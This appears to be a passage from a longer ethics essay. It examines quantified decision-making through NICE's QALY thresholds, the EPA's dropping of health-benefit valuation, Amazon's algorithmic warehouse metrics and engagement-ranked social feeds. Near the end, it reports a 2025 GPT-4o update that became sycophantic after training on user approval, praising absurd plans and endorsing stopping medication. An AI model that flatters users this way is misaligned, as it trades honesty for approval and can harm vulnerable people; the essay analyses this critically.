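Suppose Dan and Eva will both die soon without a treatment that costs £200,000 and adds ten years of life. Dan would spend those years in full health. Eva has a lasting disability that the treatment doesn't affect, so each of her years counts as 0.6 QALYs. Dan gains 10 QALYs at £20,000 each, and Eva gains 6 at about £33,300 each.

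Under the old range, Dan's treatment was at the bottom and Eva's was above the top. Eva's now falls inside the range, but Bean, Monteil and Hewitt, in *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*, note that a committee may choose which figure within the range is acceptable. One that settled on £30,000 would still fund Dan's treatment and refuse Eva's. The gap gets wider once NICE discounts later benefits, normally by 3.5 per cent a year. If the NHS pays the whole cost at the start, Dan's figure becomes about £23,000 and Eva's about £39,000, which is above the new range as well. (The figures below leave out discounting.)

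NICE judges a treatment for everyone with a particular condition rather than comparing individual patients like Dan and Eva, so a hospital would not refuse Eva a cancer drug that it gives to Dan. The difficulty arises when the disability is part of the disease. If a drug extends the lives of people with a muscle-wasting condition, for example, everyone who could benefit from it is in Eva's position.

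### Harris's objection

The philosopher John Harris attacked QALYs in his 1987 paper "QALYfying the value of life". Someone like Eva has already had the bad luck to be disabled, and the calculation then gives her a weaker claim to the treatment that would save her life. Harris called this double jeopardy. He thought each person's wish to go on living is what matters, and Eva's may be as strong as Dan's. The calculation treats saving five people with her disability as equal to saving three people without it. This sets an exchange rate between lives, and researchers have since looked for such rates in language models.

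Part of the problem may be that the weights are wrong. Most people who set the weight for a disability have never had it, and they may imagine the loss without imagining how they would adapt. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed people with serious disabilities for a 1999 paper, and more than half rated their quality of life as good or excellent. If Eva's weight should be 0.9, she gains 9 QALYs at £22,200 each, and NICE would probably fund her treatment too.

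But a higher weight makes it harder to justify treating the disability itself. Suppose a £50,000 treatment would remove it for ten years. If life with the disability has a weight of 0.6, the treatment gains 4 QALYs at £12,500 each, but if the weight is 0.9, it gains only 1 QALY, at £50,000. Many of the disabled people who want a cure also want treatment that would keep them alive, which the higher weight makes easier to justify.

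Even accurate weights would not meet Harris's objection. Suppose Eva herself chooses a weight of 0.6 because she would give up four of her ten years to be rid of her disability. That trade is within her own life, and she would get the benefit. It doesn't follow that her ten years matter less than Dan's. Rationing by QALYs uses a weight that makes sense for one person's choices to rank different people, a step that Rawls thought ignored the separateness of persons.

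The fault here lies in summing the values, and bad weights make it worse. Counting alone is not the problem, because a health service that gave every added year the same value would do as much arithmetic as NICE and still treat Dan and Eva alike.

### Someone else goes without

Defenders of QALYs reply that NICE has to consider patients it can't identify. If the NHS spends £200,000 on Eva, it can't spend that money on someone else's earlier diagnosis or shorter wait. In 2015 the economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that extra spending elsewhere in the NHS gained a QALY for about £13,000. At that price, £200,000 would buy about 15 QALYs, more than either Eva or Dan would gain. A generous threshold can therefore harm patients overall, although the people harmed rarely find out.

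This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks that the NHS should pay whatever a treatment costs, but it doesn't show that Eva should go without. If there is money for only one of them, tossing a coin between her and Dan produces 8 QALYs on average instead of 10, and Harris could say that treating them as equals is worth losing 2 QALYs.

Peter Singer and three colleagues answered Harris in 1995 by appealing to a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a rule without knowing who they will be. Suppose you have an equal chance of being Dan or Eva, and only one can have the treatment. A rule that favours Dan gives you 5 QALYs on average, a coin toss gives you 4, and a rule that favours Eva gives you 3. Your chance of getting the treatment is one in two under all three rules, so you might as well choose the rule that favours Dan, which saves you when you would gain more from treatment.

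This reply shows that someone could prefer the QALY rule without any contempt for disabled people. But it assumes that the chooser accepts the weight of 0.6. It also treats a conflict between two people as one person's gamble, which is the step in dispute. Rawls, who made the veil famous, thought that people behind it would protect whoever ended up worst off. Real people also don't choose from behind a veil, and Eva has known for years how the rule affects her.

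### Severity weights and equal years

Since 2022, NICE has adjusted QALYs for the severity of an illness. If an illness takes away enough of the health that people of the same age and sex can expect, a committee multiplies the QALYs gained from treating it by 1.2 or 1.7. The higher figure applies when patients would lose at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95 per cent of the QALYs they could otherwise expect. Like Parfit's priority view, this gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off but still adds all the benefits together.

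If Dan and Eva would die almost at once without treatment, both qualify for the 1.7 weighting. Dan's cost per QALY falls to about £11,800 and Eva's to £19,600, so NICE would probably fund both. But the adjustment doesn't change the ratio between their costs. If the treatment cost £400,000, the figures would be about £23,500 and £39,200, and Eva's would be over the limit again.

Other measures remove the ratio. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses the prices of medicines, publishes the "equal value of life years gained" alongside its QALY results. This measure gives each added year a weight of 0.851, roughly the average for the US population, no matter who lives it. Improvements in health during years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in a QALY. Dan and Eva would each gain 8.51 units, at about £23,500 per unit. A simple count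 of added years gives each of them 10, at £20,000 per year.

| Measure | Dan's cost per unit | Eva's cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs | £20,000 | £33,300 |
| QALYs with Eva's weight at 0.9 | £20,000 | £22,200 |
| QALYs multiplied by 1.7 for severity | £11,800 | £19,600 |
| Equal value of life years gained | £23,500 | £23,500 |
| Added years | £20,000 | £20,000 |

The equal measures avoid Harris's objection in this case, but they leave out differences that patients care about. A drug that adds ten comfortable years scores no higher than one that adds ten years of severe pain. The equal-value measure can also give different totals for the same result. If one drug gives Eva ten more years, it scores 8.51, and a second drug that removes her disability during those years scores another 4, for a total of 12.51. A single drug that did both would score only 8.51. With QALYs, the total is 10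 either way. That consistency is an advantage when NICE compares thousands of treatments, but it comes from valuing each of Eva's added years at 0.6.

### American limits on QALYs

American law is in line with Harris's view. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, because officials thought its ranking of treatments relied on surveys that undervalued life with a disability. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, to use a cost per QALY, or any similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for deciding what it will cover or pay. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but bars it from relying on research that puts a lower value on extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people.

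In 2024 the health department extended the principle to hospitals, state programmes and others that receive its money. They may not deny people care by using a measure that places less value on extending life because of disability. The House of Representatives passed a broader ban on QALYs in federal programmes the same year, but it never became law.

These limits prohibit a particular use of QALYs. Researchers can still calculate them, and a measure that gives every added year the same value doesn't seem to break the rules. The limits also don't provide more money. Americans still go without treatment when an insurer refuses to pay or they can't afford their share of the bill. A decision made without a written threshold is also harder to challenge than the one in Eva's case, where she can see the figure that counted against her.

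### What happened when the EPA stopped pricing deaths

Some people would go further than Harris and refuse to put any price on life, in the belief that this protects people. American air pollution policy gives some evidence about whether it does. For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has compared the cost of its rules with the money value of the deaths and illnesses they prevent. For deaths it uses the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of dying. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* gives an example in which people will pay $10 on average to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000. Together, 100,000 of them will pay $1 million, and one fewer will be expected to die. The value of a statistical life is then $1 million, though nobody has agreed to die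 for that sum.

Unlike a QALY weight, the price is normally the same for everyone, so using it would not rank Eva below Dan. In 2003, after older people protested, the EPA dropped an alternative calculation that valued people over 70 at about 37 per cent less.

In January 2026 the agency issued new limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines, which power stations use. These gases help to form ozone and fine particles, known as PM2.5 or soot. In its economic analysis, EPA (2026) said it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" until it was confident enough in its models. Its three main reasons were that single estimates had misled the public about how much scientists knew, that an average value per ton of pollution ignored differences in weather and in how many people lived nearby, and that the effects of pollution were least certain where the air already met legal standards.

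Joselow (2026) broke the story in the New York Times, in *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution*. The agency's press secretary, Brigit Hirsch, objected to that description in a statement Newsday published: "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact." She has a point, since the analysis does describe how these pollutants damage people's hearts and lungs. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under George W. Bush, said in GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that the courts require the EPA to consider costs and benefits, but not in any particular way, and that the agency has not put a dollar value on the benefits of some other rules.

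But the EPA treated costs differently. It kept estimating them in dollars, and projected that the turbine rule would save operators between $34 million and $87 million by 2032, even though it thought its estimates for some of the turbines were probably too high. Resources for the Future replies that the agency had published ranges for its health estimates for decades, and that expert panels had repeatedly found no safe level of fine particles. Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a wide range, but leaving the benefits out of a comparison in dollars makes them look worthless.

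The agency now reports tons of pollution, but no longer estimates the number of deaths or their monetary value. Someone who thinks it is degrading to price a life can still want to know how many people a rule will save.

The turbine rule that the Biden administration proposed in 2024 would have brought health benefits worth $107 million to $505 million, according to a petition from the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups. It would have cut nitrogen oxides by 2,659 tons in 2032, while the final rule cuts them by 15 to 296 tons. Environmental groups and the oil and gas industry both challenged the final rule in court in March, as Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reported.

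In February the EPA repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power stations. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) compares the agency's analysis of the repeal with its analysis from 2024. The agency counted $670 million in savings for the companies but put no value on the extra soot and ozone, although in 2024 it had valued the health benefits of reducing them at $260 million. Two lawsuits followed, and the National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026) predicts that the judges will ask why the agency left out benefits it had the tools to estimate.

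The mercury case supports pricing less than it seems to. In 2024 the EPA expected the stricter limits to cost $790 million and produce $390 million in priced health and climate benefits. Anyone who considered only those figures would already have opposed the limits. The case for them depended partly on benefits that nobody had priced, such as less mercury in the fish people eat. Pricing protects people only from the harms it covers, and only when those harms add up to more than the savings from allowing them.

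Estimates for greenhouse gas rules, by contrast, weigh against repeal. The EPA repealed its standards for power stations in September 2026, and Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* calculates that the lost health benefits are worth more than double the agency's estimate of the savings. It projects 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050 from this repeal and other finished or proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power station rules. These are modelled results, and the administration wanted looser rules anyway, so nobody can show that the lack of a dollar figure for benefits caused the repeals. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, made a more modest claim to GBH that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore, which is hard to dispute when costs still have one.

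People who refuse to price lives can point to the US Clean Air Act, which requires national air pollution limits to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not weigh costs when it sets these limits, so the agency doesn't need to put a price on the lives they save. In 2024 the EPA lowered the limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and predicted that this would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. Under President Trump the agency asked a federal appeals court to strike the new limit down, partly because the previous administration had not considered the cost. The Climate Litigation Database's *Kentucky v. EPA* records that the court refused in June 2026.

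## Warehouse and delivery workers managed by algorithm

NICE and the EPA calculate figures for large populations, and most of the people affected never see them, but in some warehouses the figure describes one worker and can change every few seconds. Researchers call software that assigns tasks, measures performance and helps decide whom to discipline "algorithmic management". Amazon's warehouses are a well-documented example, largely because of a French investigation and the US Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff. Frederick Winslow Taylor timed workers' movements with a stopwatch more than a century ago as part of his "scientific management", but automation does it faster, covers every movement of every shift, and can leave workers with nobody to appeal to.

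### From a scan to a written warning

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses use a scanner whenever they shelve, fetch or pack an item. Amazon uses data from each scan to calculate how well each employee works, how productive they are and when they are inactive, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024), a statement by France's data protection regulator, CNIL. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* counts 43 quality indicators. Supervisors can see the time of each scan, how many items someone has scanned in the last hour, and any interruptions.

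The Senate investigation found three main measures in American warehouses. One, the "rate", is the number of tasks a worker completes in an hour. Workers who put items into storage reported targets of up to 350, and those who retrieve them reported up to 450. For people loading small packages into a heat-sealing machine, the target could be 600, or one package every six seconds. Over a ten-hour shift with an hour's break, that comes to 5,400 packages.

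"Takt time" is the average number of seconds between scans. One worker said he had to keep his average to 13 seconds or less, and that the clock kept running while he stretched, went to the toilet or dealt with a faulty machine. That is about 277 items an hour. If he spends six minutes in the toilet, he has to scan an item every 11.7 seconds for the other 54 minutes to stay on target.

The third measure is inactivity. Under the definitions Amazon gave the committee, "unknown idle time" builds up when a worker is logged on but inactive, or has logged off for a total of at least 30 minutes without a valid reason. A worker with more than an hour of it in a shift has "time off task".

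Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. In its published reply to the committee, it says it bases expectations on what the team at each site is achieving that week, adjusted for factors such as the season, so it asks only for what the vast majority of workers are already doing. This rules out targets that nobody could reach, but if people speed up because they fear falling behind, a target based on their output will rise too.

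Every week, Amazon also compares each worker with others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5 per cent may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon says this is very rare. In a group of 400, 20 people will be in the slowest 5 per cent however fast the whole group works. An internal document from 2020 limited the rule to workers who were also at half the expected rate or less. The HELP Committee could not establish whether that condition still applied.

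According to Amazon's records, an employee at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, accumulated 48 minutes of unknown idle time in one morning in December 2023. He told his manager that he had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking to and from the toilet in a building of about a million square feet, and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

The scanner recorded that he had stopped but not why, so this is a good example of the omission objection. The software didn't make the decision alone, though. A manager heard the explanation, could excuse the time, and excused less than a third of it.

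Managers have targets too. In at least several warehouses, a program called Apollo lists the audits that junior managers must carry out each day, many of them on the slowest workers. In one audit, the manager checks whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen and identify the number of items. One manager said her bosses judged her by results and blamed missed audits when results were poor. She disliked making people work harder, and asked, "What if that person's having a bad day?" A worker could appeal to her, but she might have little freedom to help.

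### Two French rulings on three indicators

In December 2023 CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the company's large French warehouses, €32 million. It accepted that the demands of the business could justify using scanners, but it objected to three indicators:

- the "stow machine gun", which signals an error when someone storing items scans one less than 1.25 seconds after the last
- "idle time", which signals that a scanner has been inactive for ten minutes or more
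- "latency under ten minutes", which signals interruptions of between one and ten minutes

CNIL decided that the second and third indicators could require workers to justify even very short pauses. In setting the fine, it noted that scanner monitoring differed from older methods because it was exhaustive and permanent, and that it put workers under "continuous pressure". It also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and indicators for 31 days, reasoning that supervisors could already see in real time who needed help and that weekly statistics would be enough for assessing and training people.

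Amazon responded that it measured idle time to find and fix problems in the supply chain, not to control workers' every movement. But it agreed to switch off the "stow machine gun" signal and raise the threshold for idle-time warnings from 10 minutes to 30, SecurityWeek reported.

Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful. But it found that Amazon had no good reason to keep them all for 31 days, and cut the fine to €15 million, according to the summary in ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026).

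According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the court reasoned that the "stow machine gun" indicator doesn't make anyone work faster, because it is used to find mistakes by people who may have scanned too quickly. This is convincing, because even at 350 items an hour, the highest storage target that American workers reported, a worker scans an item only about every ten seconds, so an interval of 1.25 seconds is unusual. The court also found that the latency indicator covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks. If so, a worker who stops for three minutes in the middle of the morning doesn't set it off, and CNIL's objection about very short pauses is much weaker. The finding on idle time is less reassuring. The court noted that the idle time indicator doesn't count legal breaks or pauses of less than ten minutes, but someone with a stomach illness may still have to explain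 longer pauses.

CNIL and the court applied the same article of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The article lets a company process personal data for its legitimate interests unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh them. Reasonable people will disagree about how to weigh a worker's privacy against the running of a warehouse, so this test gives the worker less security than a fixed limit would.

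### Injury rates and their comparison groups

American employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid. For 2023, the rates per 100 full-time workers were:

| Group | Recorded injuries per 100 workers |
|---|---|
| Amazon warehouses | 6.54 |
| All US warehouses | 4.8 |
| US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers | 5.4 |
| Amazon's courier and express delivery operations | 6.3 |
| US courier and express delivery industry | 9.7 |

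Amazon compares its warehouses with other large ones, because those in its comparison employ 1,400 people on average. The HELP Committee objects that only 168 of the 419 Amazon warehouses it counted had 1,000 workers or more. Those 168 also made up about two-thirds of all American warehouses of that size and employed nearly 80 per cent of the people working in them, so the comparison group consists largely of Amazon's own warehouses. When the committee removed Amazon from the group, Amazon's injury rate was nearly double that of the remaining warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023. This comparison is more useful for judging whether Amazon is unusually dangerous, though it can't show how much of the gap comes from the pace of work. Amazon does have a better record in delivery, which is different work from warehousing.

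Amazon also points out that its injury rate fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster. But the 2019 rate was 24 per cent higher than the 2017 rate, and measured from 2017 the fall is only about 10 per cent. Amazon attributes its faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, which is plausible. If so, we can infer little about how fast its workers work from how fast it delivers, and the trend doesn't test the committee's claim.

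During the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining workers for low speed and gave them more time off. An internal team, Project Soteria, found that both changes lowered the risk of injury and asked Amazon to keep them. Senior leaders refused, partly because they feared the effect on productivity and on-time delivery. Recorded injuries fell from 9.01 per 100 workers in 2019 to 6.59 in 2020, then rose to 7.64 in 2021. This fits the team's finding, but so much else changed in those years that the pattern proves little by itself.

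Amazon replies that its economists examined Soteria's methods and found them flawed, and that it never used the work. It also cites a Washington state case in which a judge threw out safety citations against the company after six weeks of testimony. By Amazon's account, the judge found that the state had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous, and the decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling is a serious point in Amazon's favour, though it does not prove that the work is safe. Amazon also notes that the committee's staff interviewed only 135 of its more than 800,000 workers in the United States. People who volunteer for such interviews probably have more complaints than most, so the interviews are better evidence of how the system works than of how common the worst experiences are.

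A second internal team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many times per shift a worker fetching items could repeat the same movements before the risk of a back injury rose, and proposed a way to keep workers below that number. According to the HELP Committee, Amazon tested how the proposal would affect "customer experience" and decided not to adopt it. Amazon describes Elderwand as a trial of forced breaks that proved ineffective. If the breaks failed to slow people down, the trial is weak evidence of what a real cap on repetitions would do.

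If the committee's account is right, the trade-off objection applies too. Amazon already had an estimate of the harm, so a better measure would not have changed its decision. Many customers get their parcels a little sooner, while a few workers get bad backs. This is much like Scanlon's case of Jones and the television viewers, except that Jones was certain to suffer and had no say in whether to wait for rescue, whereas warehouse workers accept a risk in return for pay and can leave. How much their acceptance justifies depends on whether they know the risk and have other jobs to go to.

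A utilitarian need not defend Amazon here, because the company was protecting productivity and delivery times rather than welfare, and a lasting back injury might well outweigh a great many slightly earlier parcels. But she would want to know how many injuries the cap would prevent and what losses it would cause, while someone who thinks faster delivery is irrelevant to whether to injure people could decide without those figures.

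### Whether people come to see co-workers as things

Algorithmic management may also affect how workers see one another. In a 2024 paper in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Armin Granulo and colleagues found that people managed by an algorithm were less motivated than people managed by a human to help their co-workers. They attributed this to objectification, meaning that people under the algorithm were more inclined to see their co-workers as tools.

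Testing the empirical claim requires this kind of comparison group. But a difference in people's motivation to help doesn't show how much less they would help after a year in the same building, when they know one another and may have their own reasons to cooperate. The explanation is also less certain than the difference itself, because someone who has become less helpful for another reason may also describe co-workers more coldly.

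Warehouse workers have another obvious reason not to help each other. Only the slowest 5 per cent risk discipline, and a worker who stops to help a colleague lowers her own rate and may raise her colleague's. Workers told the HELP Committee that they avoided asking teammates to help lift heavy items because they had to keep up. They might have seen their teammates as fully human and still not had time to spare. A researcher could test which explanation is right by keeping the algorithm but no longer ranking workers against each other. If they then helped one another as much as they would under a human manager, the ranking was what had discouraged them from helping.

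In 2014 Long Wang, Chen-Bo Zhong and Keith Murnighan reported four experiments on how calculation affects behaviour. Participants did either a task involving calculation or a comparable task without it, then either decided how much money to share with another person or had a chance to profit by being dishonest. Those who had been calculating behaved more selfishly or less honestly. In 2021 Peter Belmi and Juliana Schroeder found that people objectify others more at work than outside it, and linked this to the calculating, strategic way people think there.

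These results fit the claim that calculating makes people colder, but they are hard to apply to Amazon, where software does most of the arithmetic. If calculating does the damage, it should affect the managers who study the dashboards more than the people who pack the boxes. The manager who worried about someone having a bad day used the dashboards and still saw them as a person, though she is only one example. The laboratory studies also measured effects minutes after a sum, so they can't show what happens to someone who works with such figures for years.

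The moral claim doesn't depend on these experiments, because Amazon might treat its workers as fungible, in Nussbaum's sense, even if they remained close friends with each other. Haslam's account, which links seeing people as machines with indifference, does depend on this kind of evidence.

### Biased supervisors and useful measurements

People who defend algorithmic management can fairly point out that before scanners, a foreman decided who was slow, and he might favour his friends or dislike foreigners. Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente studied cashiers in a French supermarket chain who worked under different managers on different days, on schedules that were close to random. They measured the managers' bias against minorities with a test of unconscious associations. On days with more biased managers, minority cashiers scanned items more slowly, took longer between customers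 and were absent more often. Other cashiers showed no such pattern. The biased managers seem to have interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort.

Without the scanning records, nobody could have shown what the managers were doing. But if the chain had used the same records to dismiss its slowest cashiers, it would have punished people for their managers' prejudice, even though the figures were accurate.

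Measurement can also prevent injuries. Amazon uses software to direct workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and reports that this has reduced the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5 per cent and on the shoulder by 7 per cent. Elderwand's cap on movements would also have required counting them, since nobody can enforce a maximum without knowing how many a worker has made. An employer can choose to use the same scanner to enforce a minimum or a maximum.

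Some workers prefer to have an algorithm judge them. In 2022 Elena Fumagalli, Sarah Rezaei and Anna Salomons published two experiments in which workers on an online platform could pay to choose between a human and an algorithmic recruiter. Participants thought humans made more errors and gave more weight to personal characteristics, while the algorithm gave more weight to performance. Those who had done well at the task compared with others preferred the algorithm, and those who had done worse preferred the human. The experiments were about recruitment, which doesn't involve being watched all day, so they don't show that good workers would like to be managed by an algorithm.

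A vote among workers may not settle whether the algorithm is fair. If most people expect to be comfortably above the slowest 5 per cent, they might choose the algorithm and outvote the people it puts at risk. That result could be fair if the slowest were merely lazy, but it is harder to defend if some of them are ill, pregnant or recovering from an injury they got by keeping up.

### Quota laws and the right to a human decision

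California has regulated warehouse quotas since 2022, and New York since 2023. Both laws require large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing about any quota that applies to them and what may happen if they miss it. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks or using the toilet, or, in California, from following health and safety law. Workers can also ask for records of their own work speed.

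These laws mainly answer the omission objection. They limit what an employer may do to raise the rate, rather than trying to include rest and toilet visits in it, so no gain in output can justify taking away a worker's break. To that extent they also answer the trade-off objection. But they don't cap the pace of work between breaks, so an employer can lawfully demand repetitive work at a speed that leaves people exhausted, as long as the quota is public and leaves time for breaks and safety rules. The laws don't address the attitude objection, because managers can still treat a worker as a number even if she knows her rate.

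The laws also depend on what counts as a quota. In June 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas and evaluated people partly by comparing them with their peers. The commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, thought this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. Amazon's argument has some logic, because nobody can write down in advance the speed that will keep a worker out of next week's slowest 5 per cent, but that uncertainty makes the system worse for the worker than a fixed quota.

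European law puts more weight on whether a person or software makes the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under this article and the rules on informing drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers they had flagged for possible fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers.

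The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers had lost access without warning and that a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has appealed. It told the Associated Press that it dropped these policies years ago, and that drivers now get human review and can appeal (carried by ABC News as *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

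The EU's Platform Work Directive extends this approach to companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply to a review request within two weeks. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while workers are off duty. For people who count as employees, the directive also forbids using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on them or endanger their health.

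The right to a human decision comes closest to answering the attitude objection, because somebody has to consider the driver's own case and give reasons. It also helps with what the metrics omit, since a driver can explain that her ratings fell because passengers disliked her accent. The ban on undue pressure is the kind of limit that the trade-off objection calls for, though courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue. None of these rules requires a platform to stop ranking people.

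Most warehouse employees fall outside the directive because they don't work through a platform. They can still rely on Article 22 if software dismisses them without human involvement. The article would have done little for the man in DuPont, whose manager listened to him, subtracted the walking time and issued the warning anyway. A human reviewer protects workers only if she is free to disregard the number, which is difficult when her own manager is watching her numbers.

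## Feeds and chatbots tuned to engagement and approval

Amazon's workers put up with the scanner because they need the job, but nobody has to open a social media app, so someone who spends an hour on one seems to have wanted to. Companies that rank posts by engagement (clicks, replies, viewing time and other responses) rely on this reasoning, as do companies that train chatbots on users' approval. If it were sound, the omission objection would have little force here, because the score would already reflect what each user cares about.

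### How a feed chooses the next post

When someone opens the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, the software collects candidate posts, some by people she follows and some from the rest of the platform. A model then predicts how she will respond to each one. According to PPC Land, the code that X published in January 2026 predicts 15 responses. They include liking, replying, reposting and lingering on a post, and also blocking, muting or reporting its author. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes the final score as a weighted combination of the predictions:

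score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Each p is the predicted chance of a response, and each w is the weight the company gives it. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −50. A friend's holiday photo with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. An insulting political post with a 4 per cent chance of a like, a 5 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.1 per cent chance of a block scores 0.04 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.24. The post ranks above the photo because a furious reply counts as much as a delighted one.

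### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which are based on what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking served both. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that the ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Someone who follows angry people will find anger in both sets, so comparing them separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom she chose to follow. The participants then answered questions about every tweet, in random order.

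The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political sides, by 0.24. (The standard deviation here measures how much the tweets in the chronological list varied.) After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side. The researchers didn't ask whether people saw their opponents as less than human, which is different from feeling worse about them.

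Participants wanted to see tweets like those the algorithm chose slightly more than tweets like the most recent ones, by 0.06. For political tweets, they preferred ones like the most recent, by 0.18. Engagement is therefore some guide to what people want, but a bad one for politics, where a post can hold someone's attention because they dislike it. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so a company that looked only at usage would have seen no problem.

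The audit recorded reactions immediately after reading, which may not last. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues looked for longer effects in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023 they paid almost 5,000 American users to keep either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative opinions. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists whose posts they still saw afterwards.

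Neither switch changed people's hostility to the other party or their satisfaction with life, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that ranking by engagement makes users miserable. But it does weaken the companies' defence, because if the feed influences whom people follow, it has partly shaped the choices it then uses as evidence of what they want.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

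On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and applauding someone's decision to stop taking medication. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their interests. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

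OpenAI published two blog posts explaining what had happened. It trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making the kinds that score well more likely, and the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI thought the new score had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't blame the ratings alone, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

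Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But it did well in the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release. It released the model because of these good results, and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

The omission objection mainly applies here, since a thumbs-up records whether an answer pleased someone but not whether it was good for them. The trade-off objection also applies. Most people lose little when a chatbot overpraises their poetry, but someone having a manic episode could lose a great deal. A few such people hardly affect an average of millions of ratings.

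Asking users to rate more carefully may not help much. In a paper posted in October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did. They then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, but the other people in these conflicts had no way to rate the answers.

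OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave sycophantic replies in under 6 per cent of its targeted tests, down from 14.5 per cent. Some users missed GPT-4o's warmth and complained, so OpenAI quickly restored access for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. Crude flattery seems easier to reduce now that companies test for it. Milder flattery is harder to define, because a warm, uncritical answer may be just what someone needs after a bereavement but a disservice when they are about to invest their savings. Companies also still have a commercial reason to make chatbots that people like returning to.

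### Why a partial measure can help and then harm

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of scientists whose employers judge them by how many papers they publish. The scientists respond by splitting their results into fragments, which makes their publication count a less reliable measure of their work.

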